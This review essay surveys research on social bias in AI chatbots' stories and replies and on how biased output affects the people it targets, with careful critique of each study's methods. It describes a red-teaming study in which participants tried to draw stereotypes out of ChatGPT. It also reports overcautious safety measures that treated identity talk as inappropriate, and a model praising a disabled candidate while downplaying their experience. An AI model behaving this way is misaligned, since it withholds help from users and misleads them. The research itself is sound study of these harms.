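The paper's most dramatic claim, that subordinate portrayals of minorities are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely than empowering ones, is less reliable than its counts, because the ratio becomes very high when a name hardly ever appears in the dominant role. Juan, for example, was a star student in 12 stories and a struggling one in 2,213, a ratio of 184. Another 12 stories with Juan as the star would halve the ratio to about 92, which is still a very large imbalance. Models also tend to reuse the same few names. Amari, a mostly Black name, was the star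 student 1,251 times and the struggling one twice, and all 1,251 star students came from one model, Google's PaLM 2.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed too. Phrases such as "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", or an American doctor with a patient, left the second character's nationality open. This may have encouraged models to make that character a foreigner, as they did in many stories. In one from Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in a Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language. But the wording can't explain why white characters were still overrepresented in the neutral stories, which had no second character.

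In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the 150,000 classroom stories in the same collection. Maria is the struggling student in about 93% of the 13,346 stories in which she appears. Sarah struggles in fewer than 25% of her 26,682 stories and helps others in about half. Only 47 stories mention Native Americans, and in over 75% of those they are a topic in a history lesson. One of the exceptions describes a Native American boy who is good at economics as someone who "defied stereotypes".

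Half of these prompts ask for a struggling student, so some characters named Maria would fill that role even if the model assigned names at random. A neutral story has one main role, a student who excels, and a mentoring story has two, a star student and a struggling one. With random assignment, each name would therefore go to the struggling student in about a third of its appearances. Maria is far above that share and Sarah somewhat below it, so the design of the prompts doesn't explain the result.

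Vassel and colleagues also see a disparity in the subjects Maria studies, because 70% of her stories take place in the humanities and social sciences. The same kind of check gives this claim less support, since 10 of the 15 school subjects in the prompts belong to that category and chance alone would give 67%.

The paper's title refers to psychosocial impacts, but no readers took part in the research. Vassel and colleagues infer the impacts from older psychology experiments, such as ones in which brief exposure to words associated with women shifted women's stated preferences from maths towards the arts. They also chose the stories they quote for being the "most egregious", so the quotations show how bad a story can get but are poor evidence of what a typical one is like. The counts avoid this selection problem, but they describe thousands of stories, and a pupil who asks a chatbot for one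 story reads about only one Maria. She might notice the pattern if her teacher used the same model to generate a whole year's worksheets, but nobody has tested whether she would or how it would affect her.

### Later models

The models in those two papers are now old. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 650,000 stories written by 23 newer models in ten languages. Most of the team work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added. They kept a pairing if it was statistically significant and the fixed trait made the other at least twice as likely as usual. Then 247 people in the UK judged whether each pairing reinforced a harmful stereotype.

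Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 pairings that the raters considered harmful. All of them tended to put non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 tended to put Jewish characters in finance. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, which is close to what happened to Maria. Larger models did no better than small ones, and even models that get nearly everything right on a standard multiple-choice test of bias produced these pairings.

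This isn't a strict repeat of the work by Shieh and colleagues, because the prompts state part of the character's identity. The raters in the UK may also be poor judges of what is insulting in Hindi or Arabic, which matters because about half of the harmful pairings appeared in only one or two languages.

When a prompt doesn't specify a character's identity, current models sometimes err in the opposite direction and overrepresent women. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to invent an American chief executive 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women hold 33% of such posts and make up about half of the population.

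Whether this counts as omitting men depends on the comparison. Shieh and colleagues compared characters with the US population, and by that standard men are missing. Someone who wants fiction to mirror today's boardrooms would find the gap even larger, while someone who wants girls to picture themselves in the job may not mind it. Zheng and colleagues argue that no dataset can settle which comparison is right, and that whoever runs the test must defend their choice. For an ordinary invented character, they prefer a comparison with the country's population over one with the people who currently hold the job, because discrimination is part of why those people hold it.

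The choice of target greatly affects the score. Zheng and colleagues measured how far the mix of characters in a model's stories was from the target mix, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When they replaced population shares with equal shares for every category, the score for a given set of prompts changed by about 0.3 on average, although the stories were the same. With equal shares, splitting one category into two also raises the combined target share for its members. Any single figure for how much a model "omits" a group therefore depends on a judgement about what fair representation would be.

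Models also rarely make animal characters female. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a very short story about a talking animal of unstated gender. Of 23,800 stories, 40.6% used masculine pronouns and 2.2% feminine ones. Most of the rest used "it" or repeated the animal's name. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed a nearly identical story and chose masculine pronouns about as often as the models did (39.9%), but feminine ones much more often (13.4%). The problem isn't shrinking with newer releases either, since GPT-5.1, the most recent OpenAI model tested, made 65.2% of its animals male.

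Walsh hypothesizes that companies, by using neutral language to avoid gender bias, have "basically erased female animal characters" (University of Washington, 2026). This would fit with the surplus of female executives, since critics have complained for years about male executives in machine-written text and probably few have complained about male animal characters. But the explanation remains a guess. It is also debatable how much harm there is in calling a pig "it" for three sentences. I expect the pattern to matter more across many generated picture books than in any one of them.

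Other work suggests the same side effect of caution. For *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund generated stories in Swedish and English. They found that dominant identities were often the default and that safety measures could treat any discussion of identity as inappropriate. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) covers 450,000 completions from GPT-2 to GPT-5. It finds that sexual violence and physical threats became rarer with each generation, but argues that gender bias changed form rather than shrinking.

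The default character is also young, and middle-aged characters are rare. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and an older Llama write 594 stories about everyday matters such as online banking and making friends. When the prompt said only "a person", the median age of the main character was 30, and 6% were between 40 and 59. When the prompt said "an older adult", the median was 72.

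The stories about older people are warm, which makes them hard to fault. A younger character helps the protagonist in about 55% of them, while a friend of the same age does so in only 8%. In one, an automated fridge announces that it has locked the protein drawer for its owner's protection. In another, Margaret is keen on a new career "despite her age". Still, older protagonists solved their own main problem in 46% of the stories, compared with 57% for younger ones. That gap could be due to chance, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the models portray older people as helpless. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, which suggests one stock idea of old age with small variations.

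### When an identity takes over

A chatbot can exclude people by leaving them out, or by including them but writing only about the trait that sets them apart.

Early language models had trouble even with using a person's stated pronouns. *MISGENDERED*, a 2023 benchmark by Hossain, Dev and Singh, states which pronouns someone uses and has a model fill in a missing pronoun. These models did much worse with "they" than with "he" or "she", and worst with newer pronouns such as "xe".

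ChatGPT seems to have improved on some of this fairly quickly. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) had it write 40 stories about a non-binary person who buys a car, goes to college, applies for jobs or simply has experiences, and it used "they" consistently. But when the prompts said only "a person", it used "she" in 22 of 40 stories, "he" in 15, no pronoun in 3 and "they" in none.

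The stories that did have a non-binary character tended to focus on that identity at the expense of everything else. These characters' most frequent trouble was misgendering, while the men's troubles were mostly unemployment and rejection letters. The non-binary characters also often had goals such as advocating for inclusion. Identity came up even in a story about buying a car, where a character called Jordan liked one because its ability to meet diverse needs reflected "their fluid identity".

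This is hard for developers to get right. Non-binary people do face misgendering, and a chatbot that never mentioned it could fairly be accused of erasure. But a person who wants a story about buying a car, with a main character like themselves, gets a lecture on being non-binary. Gaba and colleagues also interviewed 25 people. The non-binary and transgender participants, nine in all, described the replies as condescending and stereotyped, while the eight men had fewer concerns.

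Disabled people described something similar in *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 56 participants in 19 focus groups questioned a dialogue model about disability. The model's replies focused too much on physical disability. They portrayed disabled people as sad, lonely and wishing to be "fixed", or as an inspiration to everyone else. Such text gets past raters because it is hard to single out an offensive sentence, even though the whole is wearing to read.

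Later research suggests that the assumption persists even when a chatbot praises someone. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT evaluated two CVs that differed only in whether they mentioned disability. It often added overly positive remarks about the one that did while subtly playing down the candidate's experience, so a candidate who read only the compliments would not notice the problem.

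A chatbot can take the wrong tone even when it is explaining prejudice. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how models and disabled people explain *ableism*, prejudice against disabled people. The models recognised some ableism, but their explanations lacked nuance, relied on wrong assumptions and came across as judgmental.

### Poorer replies

Chatbots can exclude people in how they describe them, and also by giving some users worse answers because of how those users write or speak.

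In an early test, Fleisig and colleagues (*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, 2024) sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British and eight others, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and African American English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies. On average, replies to the eight other varieties showed less comprehension and more stereotyping and condescension than replies to the two standard ones. GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 did, but its replies contained more stereotyping.

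Both models are several generations old, and the newer evidence on text is patchier. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) had small models, including a version of Claude Haiku, guess people's backgrounds from their writing. The models inferred limited formal education and a working-class background from African American English. A model that draws such inferences might well pitch its answers at a lower level, but the study didn't test this.

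Education Week (2026) reports a more direct test, on feedback for student essays. The researchers first requested feedback without describing the writer, then added descriptions covering race, gender, disability and command of English. The models were more likely to urge writers to "polish" their work when the writers were described as students of colour. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, differences in the essays are unlikely to explain this result. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models, which are the kind that school products use but not the newest available.

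Spoken chatbots add the problem of accent, which users can't edit out as they can words in a typed message. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) synthesised 40 questions (such as asking for a pay rise or enquiring about a flat) in six accents, with a male and a female voice for each accent. This gave 480 recordings, with only the voice differing between versions of the same question. They played the recordings to three models that process speech directly and scored how close each reply was in meaning to its question.

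LFMAudio2-1.5B's replies to the Eastern European woman's voice stayed closer to the question than its replies to the man's (0.77 against 0.65). OmniVinci gave slightly better replies to the male voice in five of the six accents. Qwen3-Omni was the most consistent of the three models across voices.

The researchers also labelled a reply as low-quality if its score was in the bottom quarter for that model. Depending on the accent and gender, 15% to 33% of replies fell into this group, or 6 to about 13 of the 40 replies per voice, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Each combination of accent and gender also relied on a single speaker's voice, so an apparent effect of accent could come from something else about that person. The study shows that replies can vary when the words stay the same, but it's too small to show which accents get worse replies.

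The score also doesn't measure rudeness. In a second part of the study, 24 people asked the questions aloud and judged the replies, both to their own voice and to a version of it converted to a different accent or gender. Another 19 listened to recordings. Several participants objected to a reply that told the speaker to say it again in English. One called this "very rude", and another pointed out that it would be dangerous if somebody were trying to report a safety problem. The people listening to recordings rated a questionable reply about housing 3.4 out of 5 for acceptability, while those who heard it as the answer to their own converted voice rated it 1.2. The comparison was exploratory and involved very few people, but it suggests that people who review transcripts may underestimate how bad such a reply feels to receive.

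Participants also tried to explain what they heard. One wrote that the AI "responds better to male voices and takes the issue more seriously". But the researchers had assigned good and bad replies to the voices at random, so there was no such preference in the interactive part. This mistake is easy to make because nobody can tell from one conversation whether a bad answer is due to their accent, a noisy line or a poor product. As a result, some people will mistake ordinary failures for prejudice, while others will dismiss real prejudice as bad luck.

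### What alienated users do

In the interviews, people who felt that a chatbot was made for somebody else did not always stop using it.

Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ and 13 non-LGBTQ+ people about using chatbots for emotional support. Many of the LGBTQ+ participants turned to a chatbot because they lacked support elsewhere, and some used it to rehearse coming out or going on a date. They valued having somewhere safe to talk but complained that the replies were too general to deal with their particular difficulties.

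Some of the advice was worse than bland. Chatbots could suggest coming out to unsupportive parents, which might put a person in danger. This seems a clear case of an exclusionary norm. The advice is kind and may be right for someone whose family will take the news well, but it treats such a family as typical. Users with no one else to ask are also the least likely to get a second opinion.

Disabled users similarly rely on chatbots that irritate them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews research in which disabled people took up language models early and used them intensively, despite finding ableist assumptions in them. Autistic workers in one study described a chatbot as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. Non-binary participants interviewed by Gaba and colleagues complained about ChatGPT's condescension but also reported relatively high trust in how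 well it performs.

People who keep using a chatbot may have to do extra work. Some neurodivergent users adapt to the system, as the speech recognition users did by changing how they speak. The same review mentions neurodivergent users' elaborate routines for writing prompts. It isn't clear how much of that effort compensates for poor service and how much is skilled use, since many enthusiasts write elaborate prompts.

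Extra explaining can help. *Insidious by Design* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT was given the name of a South African academic and asked to continue a story. It put her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When she used her own account, the character became a researcher in the South African town of Makhanda who drank rooibos tea and worked on her students' theses. A New Yorker would have got a plausible setting the first time, without telling the chatbot anything.

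Other users take a risk when they explain their circumstances. A gay teenager who says nothing about his parents may get advice meant for a more accepting family. A non-binary person who doesn't mention their gender gets stories about men and women, but mentioning it may lead to a story like the one about Jordan and the symbolic car. An applicant with bipolar disorder who wants help with a letter to a landlord has to decide whether mentioning the diagnosis will lead the chatbot to write a more useful draft or a more cautious one. People whose lives fit the models' default assumptions seldom face this choice.

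No one knows how many people give up on chatbots altogether. Ma and colleagues interviewed people about chatbots they had used for support, but someone who quit after one useless or insulting answer is unlikely to volunteer for such an interview. Companies could check their records to see whether users who write in some dialects abandon conversations more often than others. They would have to guess each user's dialect, though, and the classifiers that sort web pages by dialect have made many mistakes.

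## What exposure does to the people targeted

Vassel and colleagues inferred the psychological impact of biased stories without showing the stories to anyone. Other researchers have measured how people feel, or what they believe, just after a machine has misheard them, stereotyped them or told them something sexist. Only a few such studies exist, so most of the evidence on depression and anxiety comes from the much larger body of research on discrimination by people.

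### A voice assistant that mishears people

For *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Wenzel et al. recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice assistants. The participants thought they were trying out a new voice assistant over Zoom, but a researcher was playing them prepared replies in a synthetic voice that sounded like a white woman's.

Each participant made 14 requests, including three to warm up. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received one wrong reply (7.1%). The other half received five (35.7%), about the error rate that earlier research had found for Black speakers. The assistant's mistakes included failing to understand a request for restaurants, playing Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and setting a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. No reply mentioned race, so the experiment tested the effect of poor service, which may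 differ from the effect of hostile language.

Black participants who got five errors from the assistant reported more self-consciousness, less positive mood, and lower individual and collective self-esteem than Black participants who got one. They also rated the assistant lower on average, at 4.46 compared with 5.30, a difference of about 0.96 standard deviations. White participants rated it 5.06 after five errors and 4.77 after one, a gap that could be due to chance. The extra errors seemed to lower White participants' individual self-esteem too, but significantly less than that of Black participants.

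Four extra mistakes are a very mild form of exclusion, so any measurable effect on self-esteem is surprising. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. With about 27 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Significant effects found in studies this small therefore tend to be overestimates, and this study could have missed a moderate effect on white participants. Wenzel et al. had also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety. That is arguably the most important outcome on their list for mental health, but they don't include it in their summary of the effects.

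Because the researchers assigned the error rates at random, the errors probably caused the differences among Black participants. It is less clear why white participants reacted differently, since researchers can't assign race at random. Wenzel et al. think being misunderstood reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak, while white users blame the machine. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, Wenzel adds that everyday miscommunication and racism may build up, making each new instance more harmful.

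Interviews make this explanation more plausible. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which African American users found speech recognition errors culturally insensitive and felt that the technology was not designed for them. Wenzel and a colleague later interviewed 16 people who had had problems with voice assistants and identified six potential harms, including emotional harm and harm to cultural identity.

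It isn't safe to assume that telling users a system is biased would remove the harm, because *This Wasn't Made for Me* suggests that some self-blame may persist even when people can see the structural cause. According to *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024), an early theory held that people protect their self-esteem by attributing bad events to discrimination instead of to their own failings. Later research did not support this as a general rule. The current version of the theory predicts that subtle or ambiguous slights, such as a misheard request, do more harm than blatant ones because people are more likely to blame themselves for them. Wenzel et al. suggest ways for an assistant to take responsibility after an error, but they didn't test them in their experiment.

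### Forty-five minutes of stereotypes about oneself

The most direct evidence on discriminatory text comes from South Korea. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard them as less able than graduates of Seoul's prestigious universities, and this prejudice affects hiring, dating and marriage. People can easily justify it because a degree looks like a fair measure of effort.

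The participants did *red-teaming*, which means trying to make a system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix it. Each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They completed questionnaires just before and after.

| Measure | Change | t | d = t/√20 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary distress | rose | 4.81 | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
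| Negative mood | rose | 4.45 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | rose | 3.17 | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | fell | 2.10 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | fell slightly | 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive mood | fell slightly | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.708 |

*Stigma consciousness* is how much a person expects others to stereotype them. Within collective self-esteem, how participants thought others saw their group and how worthy they felt as members of it both declined significantly. Their own opinion of the group did not change significantly.

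The fourth column comes from a short calculation. The researchers compared each person's score before the session with the same person's score afterwards, using a paired t-test:

t = average change / (standard deviation of the changes / √n)

The effect size that Kim and colleagues report is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which equals t / √n. With 20 participants, √n is about 4.47, so the effect size for distress is 4.81 / 4.47, or 1.08. The other published effect sizes match this formula, apart from rounding.

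These effect sizes look larger than they would if the researchers had compared two separate groups. The usual effect size divides by how much people differ from one another, while this one divides by how much their changes differ. If scores vary equally before and after, the two are related by:

usual d = paired d × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the scores before and after. If r is 0.5, the effect on distress stays at 1.08. If r is 0.8, it drops to about 0.68. The rise in distress is substantial in either case, but it is a mistake to set 1.08 beside an effect size from an ordinary two-group experiment.

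The evidence on self-esteem is weaker than it first appears. With 20 people, an effect has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the fall in collective self-esteem is barely significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for testing six measures. Kim and colleagues describe individual self-esteem as stable and suggest that participants may have protected themselves by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. But individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and a study of this size would fail to detect a real effect of 0.27 about four times out of five. The researchers report no test of whether the two kinds of self-esteem changed by different amounts, so there may be no difference to explain.

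#### How participants described the session

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's statements without contesting them. Others felt that their future might not turn out well, or that their group identity had become more important than who they were as individuals. Two felt drained and ashamed. No participant later reported lasting distress, but the researchers did not take systematic follow-up measurements.

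Participants found some polite replies as hard to deal with as insults. They most often flagged the presumption that people from regional universities are inferior, marking it 35 times. They also objected to replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by themselves.

Several participants took the chatbot's statements as evidence of what other people privately think. One said that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the system had learned from society. Before the session, this participant had given the lowest possible rating for discomfort about the stereotype. The reasoning is partly right, because models do absorb prejudices from their training text. But when a chatbot plays a snobbish interviewer at the user's request, its statements don't represent the average opinion of Koreans. Chatbots may hurt more in this respect than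 a bigoted stranger, who is easier to dismiss as one person with a grudge. The study had no human comparison to confirm this.

Most participants still valued the session and were willing to do it again. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Some took pride in finding biases that outsiders would miss, and some found it comforting when the chatbot refused to demean them. One felt sad reading the replies and proud of having got the chatbot to produce them. Participants who were more satisfied with their own university had smaller increases in distress. This is consistent with the idea that a secure group identity protects people, but a correlation among 20 people is weak evidence.

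#### What the design leaves open

The study had no control group, so the chatbot's output may not have caused all the rise in distress. Participants rated the effort of the task at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found it more frustrating had larger increases in negative mood. They also drew on painful memories to write their messages. One participant felt ashamed of trying to make the chatbot call people like them inferior, even though, according to the researchers, every attempt failed. A control group could have spent the same time trying to draw out stereotypes about a group they didn't belong to, which would have been just as tiring but less personal.

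Unlike an ordinary user, the participants asked for discriminatory output, knew why they were asking, and counted each offensive reply as a success. This may have made the session easier to bear than an unexpected insult from a chatbot they trusted. The session could also have been harder to bear, since few people would otherwise read stereotypes about themselves for 45 minutes on end. There was no comparison to show which effect was larger.

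Of 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of trauma and might have reacted worst, which probably lowered the average distress. They also asked applicants about past discomfort over the stereotype, to make sure it was relevant to them, and this may have raised the average. Excluding vulnerable people was clearly right, but the study therefore can't show how they would react.

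### When users believe the stereotype

A stereotype can also harm people if they come to believe it, even if it doesn't distress them at the time. In Corrigan's account of self-stigma, people have to agree with a stereotype before they apply it to themselves. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have studied this step using the stereotype that men are better than women at maths.

In an experiment with 990 people, reported in *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025), women were more likely to believe a stereotype when an animation made the chatbot look as if it were typing. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot seeming more human.

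The team then reported two experiments with 2,065 US adults in *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype*. Both were preregistered, meaning the team had publicly recorded its plans in advance. This time the effect appeared only in politically conservative women, not in liberal women or conservative men. The latest version, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, covers four experiments with 2,774 people and again finds the effect on the maths stereotype only in conservative women.

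In the last of these experiments, the chatbot asserted a different gender stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe. It influenced liberal women only indirectly. Lifelike features made the chatbot seem more human, and women who saw it as more human tended to believe it more. The researchers assigned the features at random, but they couldn't assign how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so something else about these women might explain the link between seeing it as human and believing it. This is therefore weaker evidence than the result for conservative women.

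People may be most open to a chatbot's stereotype when it fits what they already half believe, whatever their politics. This is plausible, but the finding has narrowed from women in general to particular groups of women with particular stereotypes. An effect that appears only in some subgroups is more likely to be a fluke, even in large samples, so a replication by another team would be useful.

All the comparisons were between chatbots that made the same claim with or without lifelike features. The results show that presentation can make a sexist claim more credible to some of the people it demeans. We can't tell from them how much hearing the claim changed women's beliefs, because there was no comparison with a group that didn't hear it. The results also concern how accurate women thought the stereotype was, and a woman can accept a claim about women on average without feeling worse about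 her own ability.

Even so, the experiments tested a more realistic situation than the Korean study did. Most discriminatory output from current chatbots is probably closer to a calm, false generalisation in a helpful reply than to a stream of abuse. A reader who believes such a reply may feel no distress, so a mood questionnaire would not detect the harm.

### Discrimination by people

Researchers have studied discrimination by people far more than discrimination by chatbots. Emmer and colleagues pooled 73 randomised experiments, with 12,097 participants in total. In these, researchers exposed people to discrimination or had them think about it, then measured their mental health straight away. The average effect size was −0.30, on a scale close to Cohen's d, which means that the average person in the discrimination group had worse mental health than about 62% of the control group.

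The effect was −0.25 in experiments that involved a single event and −0.55 in those that presented discrimination as pervasive. It also tended to be larger for people from marginalised groups (−0.34) than for others (−0.16). Discrimination based on sexual orientation had a larger effect (−0.66) than racism (−0.32) or sexism (−0.30).

The difference between single and pervasive discrimination matters for chatbots. If a user sees a reply as an isolated mistake by one machine, the lower figure is probably the better guide. If the user thinks the chatbot speaks for society, as some of the Korean participants did, the reply may affect them more like pervasive discrimination. How users interpret a reply could therefore matter as much as its content, though no experiment has yet tested this with a chatbot.

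This research defines mental health broadly, and the largest effects were on externalising reactions such as anger and hostility (−0.66), compared with −0.41 for distress. Anger at an insult is unpleasant but often healthy, and one of the Korean participants also reacted with anger. Most participants in these experiments were young, female and well educated, and Emmer and colleagues marked down the quality of every study because none had a representative sample. They argue that the true effects are probably larger, because ethics committees don't allow researchers to discriminate against people severely. That argument is reasonable for severe discrimination, but it gives no reason to expect larger effects from a chatbot's clumsy remark.

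Studies of everyday life cover longer periods, but researchers can't assign discrimination at random. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014) combined data on 144,246 people and found a correlation of −0.23 between perceived discrimination and well-being. *Racism as a Determinant of Health* reports the same correlation between racism and problems such as depression and anxiety. Squaring −0.23 gives about 0.05, so discrimination statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in these outcomes. That is modest for any individual, but still important because discrimination affects millions of people.

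Online discrimination is a closer comparison for chatbots, since the insults also appear as text on a screen. *Beyond bytes* (Imperato and Mancini, 2025) combined 47 studies with 40,535 participants. People who had experienced discrimination online had poorer mental health (an association of −0.37), as did bystanders who had only witnessed it, though that association was weaker (−0.26).

Other studies have found weaker associations. In *Online Racial Discrimination and College Student Mental Health*, the standardised associations between online racial discrimination and depression were about 0.1, whether students had been targeted or had witnessed it. The link between depression and a lack of social support was more than twice as strong.

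All of these associations could partly run in the other direction. People who are depressed may notice more slights, remember them better or spend more time online. *Racism as a Determinant of Health* found weaker effects in studies that followed people over time than in those that questioned them once, as one would expect if mood partly explained how much racism people reported.

#### Following people from day to day

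Tynes, McGee and English (2025), in *Adolescents' Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes*, dealt with the order of events better than most studies by giving 141 Black adolescents in the US a short survey every day for a week. They reported an average of 3.2 experiences of online racism a day. After a day with more online racial discrimination than usual for them, the adolescents had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The analysis allowed for the possibility that poor mental health on one day led to more reports of discrimination on the next.

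This study also comes closest to linking a machine's bias with symptoms of mental illness. Its questions covered biased search results and photo filters that made the user look more European. Such experiences predicted more anxiety the next day (0.16 in the model's units), with a 95% credible interval, the range of plausible values, from 0.01 to 0.29. For depressive symptoms, the estimate was 0.14, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.25. Both intervals extend to around zero, so the real effects might be negligible. The data are also from December 2020, before ChatGPT, and a filter that lightens someone's skin may affect them differently from a chatbot's statement about their race.

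Comparing participants gives less worrying results than comparing days. Adolescents who reported more discrimination or algorithmic bias over the week were more anxious overall but not more depressed, even though a day with more of either seems to have led to low mood the next day. A week may be too short for a difference in depression to appear.

Gibson, Knox and colleagues, in *Identifying online racism*, followed Black adolescents for longer. Increases in online racial discrimination predicted more depressive symptoms, whether adolescents were the target or saw it happen to others. Traumatic events online, such as videos of police violence, did not, which seems odd if exposure to upsetting racial content is harmful in general. The researchers suggest that the harm depends on whether adolescents recognise something as racism, which would make covert bias less harmful in this respect. The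 theory about ambiguous slights predicts the opposite, and there isn't enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

### Disputes over the underlying psychology

Wenzel et al. and Kim et al. both draw on research into microaggressions and stereotype threat, and psychologists disagree about how sound that research is.

#### Microaggressions

Emmer and colleagues summarise a 2017 critique of microaggression research by the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld. He argued that the concept was too vague and called for an explicit list of what counts, more reliable measures, evidence beyond people's own reports, and tests of whether microaggressions cause poor mental health. He also suggested that people prone to negative emotions might perceive more slights or receive more of them, so personality could explain why people who report many microaggressions also feel worse.

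Monnica Williams replied in 2020 that Lilienfeld had left out the social context. On this view, a remark is a microaggression because it expresses and reinforces an existing racial hierarchy, so a list of phrases could never be enough to define the concept. She also noted that psychologists accept many other concepts that they measure only by asking people. Her first point seems right about language in general, but it makes misuse of the label harder to identify. Relying only on people's own reports is still a weakness, even if it is common in psychology.

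Newer research addresses some of the technical complaints. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lui and Quezada, which Emmer and colleagues describe, covered 21 scales for measuring microaggressions and found that the items in most of them agreed well with one another. These scales therefore measure something consistently, though what they measure might still be partly a tendency to take offence. A study that followed people over time found that microaggressions predicted poorer mental health even after controlling for neuroticism, which is evidence against the personality explanation. But only one of the 72 samples in the meta-analysis came from an experiment.

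In another experiment, people who recalled a microaggression felt worse than people who recalled a neutral event. But recalling almost any unpleasant event would lower someone's mood, so a comparison with an equally rude remark unrelated to race would be more informative.

The voice assistant experiment avoids several of these problems. Wenzel et al. decided who would get more errors and gave everyone in that condition the same errors, so sensitive people could not have reported more slights than they received. The finding that the errors affected Black participants' self-esteem doesn't depend on whether "microaggression" is the right word for a mistake such as setting the wrong timer.

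#### Stereotype threat

Kim and colleagues call the effect of stereotype threat on performance well documented and give women's maths scores as an example, but some large replications have failed to find it. In a study published in 2018, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts set their methods in advance, tested about 2,000 secondary school pupils and found no overall effect on girls' maths scores.

Defenders of the theory reply that the effect occurs only under certain conditions, such as when a test is hard and people care about doing well in the subject. The Dutch team looked for an effect under such conditions too and didn't find one. Defenders also argue that girls in the control group already know the stereotype, so a reminder adds little. This may be true, but it is hard to test, and it would also mean that a reminder from a chatbot should have little effect on their scores.

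The failed replications concern test performance, which neither Wenzel et al. nor Kim and colleagues measured. The observed rise in distress and fall in self-esteem do not depend on whether stereotype threat affects performance. But the failed replications do weaken Kim and colleagues' prediction that repeated exposure could have far more serious consequences, because it is based partly on earlier research that suggested the decline in performance gets worse over time.

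### From an hour's distress to a lasting disorder

Depression lasts for weeks or months. Tynes and colleagues adapted a depression questionnaire that normally asks about the past two weeks, changing the period to the past 24 hours so that they could use it daily. Kim and colleagues asked participants how distressed they felt when they answered. A person can score high on such measures after a bad afternoon and recover within a few days.

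*Discrimination, Depression, and Anxiety Among US Adults* comes closer to measuring disorder because it used screening tests for possible depression and anxiety. The chance of screening positive for depression rose with exposure to discrimination, and it rose more steeply among white adults and among those in the multiracial or "other" category. This doesn't fit the simple expectation that minorities always suffer most from a given amount of discrimination. The study relies on people's own reports of discrimination, and a positive screening result isn't a diagnosis.

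Emmer and colleagues say that the small to moderate effects of discrimination probably accumulate and can seriously damage public health. But the effects can't simply add up. The adolescents in the diary study reported about 20 experiences of discrimination a week, excluding algorithmic bias. If each experience worsened mental health by 0.25 standard deviations and none of the effect wore off, the adolescents' mental health would fall by five standard deviations in a week, which is absurd. Most of the immediate effect must therefore fade quickly.

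Theories of minority stress explain more plausibly how brief events could lead to illness. Meyer's model already includes the expectation of rejection as a source of strain. In Mark Hatzenbuehler's extension of the model, described by Emmer and colleagues, stigma can also lead people to brood, withdraw from others and lose hope, which makes depression and anxiety more likely. On this account, a single insult does harm more by leading someone to expect rejection than by putting them in a bad mood.

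If so, the rise in stigma consciousness, the expectation of being stereotyped, may be the most important result of the Korean study, even though distress rose more. Some participants left thinking that other people secretly looked down on them. A second questionnaire a month later would have shown whether they still thought so. Wenzel et al. planned a field study with diaries and repeated measurements to see how people react to errors in their own homes and whether the effects build up.

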